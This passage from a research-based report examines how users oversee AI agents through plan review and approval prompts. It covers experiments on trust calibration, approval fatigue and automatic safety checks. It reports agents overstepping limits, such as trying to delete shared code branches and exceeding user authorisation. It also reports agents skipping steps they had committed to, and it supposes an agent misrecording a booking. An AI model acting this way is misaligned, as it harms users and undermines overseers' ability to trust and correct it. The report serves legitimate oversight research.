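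Fatigue seems an unlikely explanation after only five messages. The pause itself may be informative. Every version used the same detector and warning, but when the agent asks about everything, the warning appears on one of five otherwise similar prompts. When it asks only about risky messages, users can take any prompt as a sign that something needs attention, and the lack of one as a sign that nothing does. The experiment didn't test these explanations against each other. Fewer prompts also don't always make people feel more in control. The groups most likely to feel in control (86% of participants) approved every message of an agent that had no access to their secrets.

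Users who feel more in control also don't necessarily catch more mistakes. When the agent could see everything, about half of its messages disclosed something the participant had marked as private. The share of participants who noticed any disclosure was 68% when the agent asked about risky messages, 62% when it asked every time and 58% when it never asked. With 50 people in each group, the gap between 68% and 62% is three people and could easily be chance. Among those who noticed, 28 of 34 removed something sensitive when the agent asked only about risky messages, compared with 30 of 31 when it asked every time, so slightly fewer people corrected the agent under the design that made them feel more in control.

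The detector also missed 61 of 377 disclosures. If an agent asks every time, the user can still catch a disclosure that the detector misses, but an agent that asks only about flagged messages will send it without asking. Users' higher trust in the second agent is therefore justified only if it chooses well which messages to ask about.

### How well the user can specify the goal

Some requests, such as finding the cheapest refundable flight to Lisbon on 12 May, leave little room for interpretation. Others, such as finding a nice hotel, depend on preferences that the user may discover only after seeing a few options. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what a user asks an agent to do and what it does. The agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can depart from what the user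 wanted at either step.

Approval prompts do little to protect users from a badly specified goal, because each action can look reasonable on its own. A user who asked for a hotel "near the venue" might approve the search, the room and the payment, then find that the agent measured the distance in a straight line across a river. Reviewing a plan may expose the misunderstanding earlier, but only if the user already knows what to look for. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes that human involvement helps agents adapt to "criteria drift", in which requirements change during the work.

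This also makes reliability harder to measure. If the user's idea of a good hotel changes after the agent has booked one, the booking may count as correct under the original request but not under the new one. For goals like this, it makes sense for the user to delegate the search but make the final choice. In the student study's internship comparison, for example, the agent recommended an offer that the student was free to ignore, and trust was the highest of the five tasks.

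### The user's own skill

A user's skill affects both what they gain from delegating and how well they can check the result. Someone who often books complicated trips might catch 90% of the errors in multi-city itineraries, while a first-time traveller might catch 20%. If the agent makes an error in 40% of these itineraries and each missed error costs €900, the expert would lose an average of €36 per itinerary and the beginner €288. Yet the beginner probably saves more time by delegating, so the people with the most reason to use an agent may be the least able to supervise it.

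Overseeing an agent well takes more than knowing the task. The Social Science Research Council's summary of the Data & Society primer, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists four requirements for effective oversight: knowing the system's capabilities and limits, being able to observe its actions, having meaningful control over it, and intervening in time. An experienced biologist with a working stop button might still not use it if they don't know that the agent sometimes substitutes a missing data file.

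Familiarity with AI may make people more trusting without making their trust more accurate. In the privacy experiment, each extra point on a seven-point measure of self-rated AI literacy was associated with 0.37 points more trust and 0.52 points more willingness to use the agent. Every participant's agent ran on the same model, and the experiment did not test whether people who rated their literacy higher judged the agent better. A designer who gives self-described experts more permissive settings could be giving them to confident users rather than skilled ones. A short test of whether users catch deliberately planted errors would be a better basis for deciding who needs more help.

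### Comparing oversight strategies on live websites

Most experiments change one control at a time, but real products combine several. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four overall strategies for overseeing agents that operate software much as a person does, by clicking and typing. The study had 48 participants and used live websites. The strategies differed in how the user and the agent divided the work and in how closely the user was involved.

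The choice of strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them. Users of plan-based strategies encountered fewer problematic actions, but their success at intervening once such an action was visible did not improve as much.

The distinction matters because a design can reduce harm in two ways:

problems that get through = problematic actions × (1 − catch rate)

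Suppose an agent takes 20 problematic actions in 100 tasks and users catch 30% of them, so that 14 get through. Halving the number of problematic actions reduces this to 7, even if users still catch only 30%. To get the same result through better supervision, users would have to catch 65%. If the pattern Chen and colleagues found is general, designers may find it easier to reduce problematic actions than to improve supervision. But users who rarely see problems may come to trust the agent more without getting better at dealing with the problems that remain.

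No strategy was best on every subjective measure, and the clearest differences between contexts were in trust. A company that tests a strategy on shopping tasks therefore shouldn't assume that people will trust it as much for other tasks. Participants' comments suggested that to intervene, they needed both a control and the recognition, while the agent was working, that a risky moment required their judgment. With 48 participants, the study could easily have missed modest differences among the four strategies, so its results don't show that they are equally good.

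### What people say they would delegate

Surveys suggest people are more willing to let an agent choose a purchase than pay for it. In a survey by the consulting firm Accenture, reported by Chain Store Age, 32% of respondents would let an agent make the final decision about a purchase within limits such as price, but would make the payment themselves. Only 9% would let it shop autonomously and complete purchases.

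*US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, a company that sells fraud prevention. Half said they were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details, even for a purchase they had requested. Discomfort ranged from 34% among millennials to 65% among baby boomers. More respondents would share their location (38%) or calendar (34%) with an agent than their financial information (15%), and about a third would share nothing.

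Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, asked Americans about five uses of agents in financial services. For each use, between 56% and 74% said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable (*AI in Financial Services 2025 Report*, 2026).

The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,126 US adult citizens in June 2026 and reported the results in *One in five American adults under 30*. The survey asked what respondents would let AI do without human oversight. 28% said they definitely or probably would let it negotiate the price of a major purchase, and the same share would let it handle their calls and messages, but 65% said they definitely would not let it fly a passenger plane they were on.

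Professionals who already use agents at work also tend to supervise them. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Use of agents at work had risen from 31% to 59% in a year, but 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Salivio's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026) reports that the survey had 1,100 respondents in 177 countries and that 60% said their agents were blocked from making unapproved system changes.

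These percentages are not directly comparable, because "uncomfortable" and "unwilling" are different answers and the surveys describe different tasks. The surveys also record only what people say, and can't show whether respondents are too cautious.

### When users delegate too little

Undertrust is harder to notice than overtrust. An agent that books the wrong hotel leaves a bill and probably a complaint, but nothing appears in the agent's logs when a user spends half an hour on a booking the agent would have got right. The false rejection rate doesn't include this lost time either, because it counts only work the agent has already done.

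In the holiday flight example, the agent gets the booking wrong 2% of the time, at a loss of €300, so delegating without a check costs €6 on average. If booking by hand takes €10 worth of the user's time, delegating is cheaper even for someone who never makes a mistake. But a user who undertrusts the agent and believes it fails 10% of the time would expect delegating to cost €30, so she would book by hand and lose an average of €4 per flight.

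A user can refuse to delegate without undertrusting the agent. For the interview flight, an unchecked booking by the agent costs €100 on average, so a user who never makes mistakes should book it herself, even if she knows exactly how reliable the agent is. But if she gets 1% of her own bookings wrong, booking by hand costs €60 on average, including her time, while delegating and checking costs €45, so she should delegate and check. People who overlook their own mistakes when comparing themselves with an agent will tend to delegate too little.

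Reading about failures could lead users to underestimate an agent. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Such stories may be accurate and still give a poor idea of how often failures happen, especially for a different agent or task. Lack of experience may also contribute. In the YouGov survey, 52% of people who use AI at least daily would let it negotiate a major purchase without oversight, compared with 8% of those who never use it. But the survey can't show which group judges AI more accurately. It also can't show whether using AI makes people more willing to delegate, because people who already trust AI are more likely to use it.

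More supervision doesn't necessarily fix undertrust. In the privacy experiment, people who approved every message trusted the agent no more than people who could only watch. Constant approval also takes time that delegation should save, which gives a doubtful user another reason not to delegate. A better first step may be to let the agent prepare something the user can inspect at little risk, such as a draft or a refundable booking. In the Accenture survey, 31% said a successful low-risk purchase would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents, but only with protections such as adjustable permissions and an instant override.

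To find out whether users delegate too little, a company could ask them which tasks they would rather do themselves, then have the agent attempt a random sample of those tasks without taking any irreversible action. It could compare the agent's error rate and the time needed to check its work with the users' own error rate and time on those tasks. If the agent does better than users on holiday flights but worse on multi-city itineraries, encouraging them to delegate more of everything would help with the flights but lead them to delegate too many of the itineraries.

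## Asking users to review a plan before work starts

A plan review gives the user a first chance to correct an agent, before it starts the task. The agent gathers the information it needs and drafts a list of steps. The user edits the steps, asks for another draft or accepts the plan, and the agent then carries it out. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code have a "plan mode" in which the agent explores the project's files, then waits for the developer to accept its plan before changing any code.

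Besides a misread budget, a plan can reveal a wrong goal or a missing constraint. If the plan for the Lisbon trip ends with "send the user three hotel options", the agent has planned a search when the user wanted a booking. If it includes "book a hotel near the venue" but doesn't mention refunds, the agent has left out the user's requirement that the booking be refundable. The user can fix either mistake by changing a line of the plan.

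Even when every step of the plan is sound, the agent may pick the wrong dates in the hotel's calendar or click on the non-refundable rate.

### Testing plan review on everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happens when users can change an agent's plan, its actions, both or neither. The analysis covers 248 people recruited through Prolific, who each did six simulated tasks, involving no real money, with an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent's plan was flawed in three tasks (exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a TV repair) and sound in the other three (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan).

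The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60 to 64. Two groups could add, delete, rewrite or split the steps of the plan, while the other two had to use the agent's draft. In each pair, one group checked every action during execution and could let it proceed, give feedback or specify a different action. For the other group, the agent executed the plan without stopping.

For each task, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome and whether they trusted the execution to do so. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. They compared trust in the execution with whether the result was correct.

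| | No involvement | Checked actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Calibrated trust in the execution* | 66% | 65% | 64% | 65% |
| Correct results, all tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Correct results, currency exchange | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Correct results, alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Correct results, trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

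*Leaves out tasks where the user's edits made the plan worse.

Neither kind of involvement improved calibration or significantly changed participants' answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the agent. People with more experience with automatic assistants trusted the agent more, but their trust in its execution was slightly less well calibrated.

The effect on success depended on where the problem was. Editing the plan helped with the currency exchange, where users could fix a flaw in it, but hurt with the alarms, where the plan was already correct and some users made it worse. Checking the agent's actions helped with the trip to Japan, where the agent tended to select an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could edit plans also found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating. They were less confident about the plans, but no better at telling good ones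 from bad ones.

Of 717 tasks with a top-rated plan, 235 (about a third) still failed. In roughly half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. Users could not have caught these errors by reading the plan, however carefully.

### Why plausible plans cause overtrust

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy €10,000 with dollars and then sell $5,000 for euros. The agent's plan included everything the user had asked for. Its first step was to log in to the account. Its second step, "conduct foreign exchange transactions", listed both the purchase and the sale, with the right amounts and a confirmation for each.

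But this agent could take only one action for each main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. To fix the plan, the user had to split the second step in two. A tutorial had explained the rule, yet few participants who could edit the plan got a correct result.

Among participants with no involvement, 89% trusted this plan, and it failed every time. When asked about the execution, 52% still trusted it. The same group's answers for all six tasks show how little their trust followed what the agent went on to do:

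| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

Participants in the two groups that couldn't edit trusted about 87% of both the flawed plans and the sound ones. If distrusting a plan counts as rejecting it, their catch rate and false rejection rate were both about 13%, the same as if they had rejected about 13% of plans at random.

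The table also shows a weakness in how the researchers scored trust. A participant who trusted the Japan plan counted as well calibrated because the plan was sound, even though the trip almost always went wrong. One who trusted the credit card plan counted as poorly calibrated, even though the payment usually worked. The score therefore measures whether people can judge a plan, but a user deciding whether to rely on the agent needs to predict the outcome.

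The plans had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user wanted, and He and colleagues suggest that this made them plausible enough to mislead people. One participant mostly kept the agent's drafts because "they looked fine". This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it by comparing polished plans with untidy ones. The flawed plans were also all for the tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of the task.

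GPT-3.5-turbo is also far weaker than current models, so its success rates are a poor guide to how today's agents perform. A current agent would probably make both currency transactions. Users may still find it hard to spot a flaw in a well-written plan, because that difficulty depends on the reader as well as the agent.

### Reviewing a coding agent's plans

Developers have more practice at reviewing technical plans than most people have at reviewing travel bookings, and newer agents write better plans. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) presents a tool for reviewing such plans and compares it with the plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. Waypoint divides a plan into sections that the developer can comment on separately. It labels the agent's assumptions with the evidence for them, shows the alternatives the agent rejected, and ends each phase with criteria for judging whether it is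 done. It collapses details that only the agent needs.

Sixteen developers each planned two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager they hadn't worked on before. One feature let users recover deleted bookmarks, and the other let them arrange bookmarks by hand. Each developer used Waypoint for one feature and an ordinary plan mode for the other, and revised each plan until they thought an agent could carry it out alone. Agents then implemented all 32 plans without human help.

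| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Developers' requests, questions and comments | 54 | 83 |
| Asking for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Correcting what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Changing how the plan was presented | 12 | 7 |
| Trust in the planning tool (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.81 |
| Willingness to let the agent execute the plan (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |
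| Commitments the agent kept | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

With Waypoint, developers spent more of their effort on what the software should do and how to check it. They rated the plans as more complete and felt better able to judge the assumptions. But they did not rate the plans as significantly more correct, and they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. Even so, 15 of the 16 said Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do.

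In the last row, a commitment is a developer's request that became part of the accepted plan and that the researchers could check afterwards. For example, one developer wanted deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days, with the remaining time shown, and the agent built exactly that. Another, using an ordinary plan mode, asked the agent to compare the final result with every requirement. The agent included this step in the plan but never did it.

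The difference in kept commitments is large, but better reviewing may not explain it. Six of the seven broken commitments from the ordinary plan modes concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. Waypoint also instructs the agent to check each criterion during implementation and record the evidence, which could have prevented such omissions even if developers reviewed the plans no more carefully. The two sets of commitments also differed, and all 51 came from just 13 people.

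The finished features all passed the researchers' tests, but so did 16 that agents built without any plan, so planning made no difference on this measure. The tests covered only part of the work, though. One feature passed even though the agent had written only the server code and left out the planned changes to the web and mobile apps.

Developers rated their trust before the agents had implemented anything, and they never saw the code, so their higher trust in Waypoint couldn't have come from evidence about how well the agents carried out these plans. That trust may still have been justified, given how many commitments the agents went on to keep.

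### The case for and against plan review

The main argument for plan review is that mistakes are easy to fix before the work starts. Changing "hotel near the venue" to "refundable hotel near the venue" takes a few seconds, while getting a refund for the wrong room may be impossible. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Many of them put effort into planning so they would have less to review and repair later. One had learned to do this from a project in which the agent kept forgetting its technical decisions and making different ones hours later.

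Users also seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In Chen and colleagues' comparison of oversight strategies on live websites, users of plan-based strategies encountered fewer problematic actions.

The argument against plan review is that people may treat an accepted plan as evidence about work the agent hasn't done yet. Five of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used the plan as a stand-in for the agent's actual work when reviewing its output. One read the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between. One of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed before building Waypoint barely reviewed finished code because it had already appeared in the plan.

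Users may pay little attention to the plan itself. Six of those ten practitioners skimmed plans, limited their reading time or hurried through the review, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Some had a good reason, since they could undo the work or expected to inspect it later. But a user who then skims the result because she approved the plan hasn't properly checked either one.

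Agents also don't always follow their plans. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 attempts by a coding agent to fix software bugs, using four models and eight versions of the instructions. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Three of the models tended to skip reproducing the bug, and some runs did the steps in a different order. These plans came from the software around the agent instead of from a user's review, and the models were weaker than today's best. But the problem applies more widely, because a plan is usually just text that the model reads and isn't forced to follow.

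Approving a plan can lead users to trust an agent too much. Suppose the booking agent gets 40 of 100 multi-city itineraries wrong, with 10 of the errors starting in the plan and 30 arising during booking. A user who catches 60% of the planning errors prevents 6 failures, which raises the success rate from 60% to 66%. Her trust should rise by about the same amount. If she expects 90% of itineraries to be right after her review, she overestimates the success rate by 24 percentage points.

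The two experiments settle only part of this disagreement. He and colleagues show that people can miss a plan's flaws even when they can edit it. Felder and colleagues show that a better-organised plan can draw more comments on substance, and that trust can rise without a measurable gain in understanding. Neither experiment can show whether seeing a plan makes people trust an agent more, because every participant saw one. To test this, a researcher could give two groups the same agent, show the plans to only one group, and plant errors in both the plans and the execution. If plan review creates unearned trust, the group that saw the plans should catch fewer of the execution errors.

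### Designing the review

A plan has to be short enough for people to read. In Felder and colleagues' study, one practitioner said they would read at most a page before accepting a plan, and some participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* complained of too much detail. But cutting detail can hide flaws in the plan. A reasonable compromise is to show whatever the user might want to change, such as the dates, total price and refund terms, and collapse the rest, such as which sites the agent will search.

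He and colleagues also suggest showing the agent's expected action beside each step. In the currency task, the user would have seen a single purchase next to a step that listed a purchase and a sale. This is probably more useful than a longer description of the step, because the description was already correct.

Users may also get better results by stating what they want than by rewriting the steps themselves. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, users' edits lowered the quality of all three sound plans on average. Even sensible additions could make results worse. When Liu and colleagues told the agent to run the project's existing tests at the start and end, one model fixed noticeably fewer bugs, probably because the long test output distracted it. With Waypoint, developers left 56 comments and edited the text directly only twice, leaving the agent to revise the plan and show them what had changed.

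Assumptions need special attention because a polished plan can hide them. One practitioner described a plan that relied on a connection blocked by another team's network rules. The agent had missed the rules, which were in that team's wiki. For the Lisbon trip, "within walking distance" might assume that a 30-minute walk is acceptable. The agent could instead ask, "Is a 30-minute walk to the venue too far?" Users are less likely to skim past a question than a statement, but a long list of questions would soon become tiresome. The agent should look up what it can and ask only when the answer would change what it does.

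Showing users an agent's assumptions may not be enough to improve their judgment. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin et al.) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. Waypoint treats assumptions as accepted unless the developer rejects them, which avoids repeated confirmations but means an unread assumption counts as approved. Neither study compared showing assumptions with asking questions, so the advantage of questions remains a plausible guess.

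Once work begins, the user needs to know when the agent departs from the plan, especially as a final summary may reveal little about how it did the work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends that interfaces show how an agent's ongoing behaviour relates to the user's "mandate", meaning how they expect it to do the task. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) focuses on letting users inspect agents' assumptions and departures from instructions, along with the evidence for them. A useful notice for the Lisbon trip might read: "Plan: refundable room. Available now: non-refundable room, €40 cheaper. Book it?"

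An agent does not need to notify the user every time it departs from the plan. If it switches to another search site because the first is down, the user has nothing to approve. Some departures also help. Liu and colleagues found that agents could fix some bugs only without the standard plan, because following it had led them to write faulty tests and then get stuck trying to pass them. Notices should therefore focus on what the user asked for or agreed to, such as the price limit and the refund terms.

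Software can help detect when an agent departs from its plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes an automated judge that finds the plan in an agent's trace and scores how closely the agent followed it, allowing for cases where the agent had to replan. Developers can also make departures less common by repeating the plan to the agent. When Liu and colleagues did this every five steps, all four models fixed more bugs.

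A notice that the agent had departed from its plan could have caught the two worst failures in *Plan-Then-Execute*. In the currency task, the agent never made the sale listed in the plan. In the Japan task, the plan called for the user to choose an itinerary, but the agent chose one itself when it ran without stopping. A notice would help less if the plan called for a refundable room and the agent booked a non-refundable one but recorded it as refundable, because the trace would match the plan.

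## Asking users to approve each action

Accepting a plan doesn't settle most of the agent's individual actions, and approval prompts let the user decide on them one at a time. Most of the evidence on how people respond to these prompts comes from coding agents, which can ask for approval dozens of times in an afternoon.

### How approval prompts work

By default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file, but not before it reads or searches files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The user can allow the action, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask again about similar commands. Users can also turn off all the prompts with bypass mode, or write standing rules that let the agent take certain actions without asking. A rule might cover only a code formatter, or it might cover any Python program, which permits almost anything because a Python program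 can delete files or send them to a stranger.

Other products require approval for different actions. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that needed permission, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking. A user who switches from chat mode to agent mode may therefore stop seeing permission prompts.

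### Why attention falls

Suppose a coding agent asks its user to approve 60 actions each afternoon, and one in 500 is dangerous. She will see a dangerous one about every eight afternoons. For all the others, approving is correct and lets the agent continue. The result is the same whether or not she reads those requests, so she doesn't learn to keep reading them.

Reading 60 prompts at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes. If her time is worth €30 an hour and careful reading catches 90% of dangerous requests, reading is worth her time only if the average dangerous action would cost her more than about €93. Someone experimenting with throwaway code may be right to approve prompts without reading them, but someone whose agent can reach a customer database would be wrong to do so. The prompt may look the same to both.

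Users don't reason through each approval prompt. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that they have to get their own work done and judge the agent's safety at the same time. People make routine decisions quickly and automatically, and they don't switch easily to slower reasoning in the middle of a task. They are also more likely to agree with a system that presents its decision before they have formed their own, as an approval prompt does.

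Older research on computer warnings suggests that tiredness is only part of the problem. In the online experiment reported in *The Fog of Warnings*, people who had got used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a one-time security warning and were less likely to obey it. The paper attributes this to generalization rather than fatigue, meaning that people respond to a new message as they do to familiar ones. If approval prompts work the same way, a break won't fully restore users' attention, and they will pay less attention to a dangerous request because it looks like the harmless ones before it.

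Changing how a warning looks may help people keep heeding it. In a 2018 field study described by Brigham Young University's BYU News, people installed three Android apps a day for 15 days. Participants whose permission warnings looked different each time still heeded 76% of them at the end.

### What Claude Code users approve

In August 2026, Anthropic published data on Claude Code users' decisions while announcing that an automatic check would replace most prompts by default:

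| What users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% of prompts |
| Rejected a permission prompt | 3% of prompts |
| Rejected a plan | 39% of plans |
| Wrote their own rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Used bypass mode, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions |

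Many of the standing rules are broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of them allow any shell command, and another 43% allow programs such as Python that can run nearly anything. The share of users with rules of their own was growing by about one percentage point a week.

The 62% is harder to interpret because it includes both people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless test command and people who bypass every prompt. The 25% of sessions that start in bypass mode is better evidence that people are giving up on prompts, though some of those sessions may run in isolated environments where an agent can do little damage.

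Many users may approve requests reflexively, as Anthropic suggests based on a 97% approval rate, but that rate can't show whether they do. If one request in 500 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%. A user who rejects 3% of harmless requests would approve about 97% of all requests whether she catches 90% of the dangerous ones or 14%.

The contrast with plans is also weaker evidence than it looks. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes, and a plan contains many decisions. If a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each decision, independently of the others, they would find something to reject in 39% of plans with 16 decisions. Users may well read plans more carefully than prompts, but the difference in rejection rates could arise even if they read both with equal care.

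### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic ran a seeded-error test to find out whether people notice dangerous requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew the vendor was evaluating them, but didn't know what it was evaluating. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

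The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% interval about 12% to 16%). Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The company also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
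| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added very little to the check. If either one could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's block rate stayed flat. The drop in testers' catch rate is the most direct evidence so far of approval fatigue in people using agents, but it compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show it. If people who approve quickly also got through more prompts, they would make up more of the late group, and this difference between the groups, rather than declining attention, would explain some of the drop.

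Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so readers can't calculate the testers' sensitivity, meaning how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones. By the fiftieth prompt, the testers might have become worse at recognising danger or more willing to approve any command. A clearer prompt might help with the first problem but do little for people who have stopped reading.

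### Would people do better on their own projects?

The testers weren't risking their own files, could reasonably assume that the vendor had made the environment safe, and may have wanted to finish a paid job quickly. This probably made them less careful than developers protecting their own work, so the 13.6% could be too low. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, the October 2026 study of software practitioners, 82.2% of respondents to the permission questions said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

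Other features of the experiment could have made the catch rate higher than it would be in real use. People tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. The command was also clearly dangerous, whereas dangerous commands in real use can look like sensible steps in a task. In a case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. To someone skimming a request to approve that command, it would look like part of the clean-up.

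Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger. The catch rate would rise from 13.6% to 50% only if having something to lose made people nearly four times as likely to catch a dangerous command. It is therefore hard to argue that approval prompts reliably stop dangerous actions, but 13.6% isn't a reliable estimate of the catch rate for developers in general.

Anthropic's commercial interest matters more for the comparison between the testers and the check. The company was defending a change to its product, and it gives no examples of the planted commands. If they resembled the ones its engineers had tuned the check to recognise, the 89% would be too high. An earlier version of the check did slightly worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised (Anthropic). With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Even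 with a 30% miss rate, the check would still catch far more than the testers did.

Anthropic itself says that switching to the automatic check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed on his blog that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but pointed out that the check still let 11% of the commands through.

Research outside Anthropic shows that people can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. The 34 people who were asked to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary actions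 and about 6% of the necessary ones.

Yan's participants also had nothing at stake, so a lack of stakes can't fully explain the testers' poor result. But Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, each in plain language, and more than a third deserved a second look. The testers had to find one bad command among many ordinary ones. The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but the comparison fits the idea that people stop looking when bad requests are rare.

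Yan's 59.6% is also an imperfect catch rate, because some participants may have welcomed the extra help. Thirty of the 34 let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

### How practitioners say they decide

Practitioners describe their own habits more favourably than the testers' results would suggest. *Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions and 47.7% said they read requests carefully. But 33.6% said they skimmed, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Respondents could choose several answers, and the same person may read some requests carefully and skim others.

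What practitioners say they look for is mostly sensible:

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| More likely to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant access with clear limits | 81.3% |
| Look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
| Less likely to grant requests that don't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Look more carefully at unexpected requests | 63.6% |
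| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| More likely to grant a request if they trust the tool or vendor | 57.0% |
| Would never grant administrator access | 56.1% |

These rules of thumb let people spend less time on routine requests, but they work only if a dangerous request stands out. An unexpected request for administrator access stands out, but a dangerous deletion during a clean-up task may not, because the user expects deletions.

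Trust also affects how closely people check each request. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Paying less attention may be partly justified if the agent has proved reliable at similar work. But familiarity with the prompts isn't evidence about the agent, since a run of harmless requests is little evidence of what will happen when the agent meets a task it can't do.

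Some agents show reasoning text that could help users judge a request, but 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skipped reviewing it or stopped early because of limited time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee found that the reasoning disappeared once the agent gave its final answer, and another found the history of operations hard to verify. Adding more text to an approval prompt may therefore lead more users to skip it. Respondents could more easily use a short statement of what the action would change and whether they could undo it.

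The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign that the user wants the agent to stop asking. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because he was rushing to deliver something. A product that learned from his clicks would pick up how he acts under pressure and might apply that to work he cares about.

These findings are self-reported. Volunteers for a study of permissions probably think about them more than most users do, and the researchers suspect that the 33.6% who admitted to becoming less careful is an underestimate. Testing the same people with deliberately planted errors would show how closely their accounts match their behaviour.

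### Feeling safe without being safer

The experiment suggests that a user who is asked to approve every action can still miss most of the dangerous ones, though she may believe that nothing harmful can happen without her knowledge. Suppose an agent attempts one dangerous action in every 500. If its user catches 13.6% of them, the prompts reduce the rate of dangerous actions carried out to about one in 580. If her catch rate falls to 5% late in a long session, they reduce it only to about one in 526. The prompts should therefore increase her trust only slightly.

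Yan's experiment shows that people can feel in control without being well protected. Another group of 35 participants set standing rules before the day began, and the agent asked for approval only when those rules required it. They blocked about 40% of the unnecessary actions, while participants who were asked about every action blocked 59.6%. Both groups reported high control, and their ratings did not reliably differ. In the standing-rules group, most of the unnecessary actions that got through did so because participants approved them when asked. Being asked may make people feel in control regardless of how they answer.

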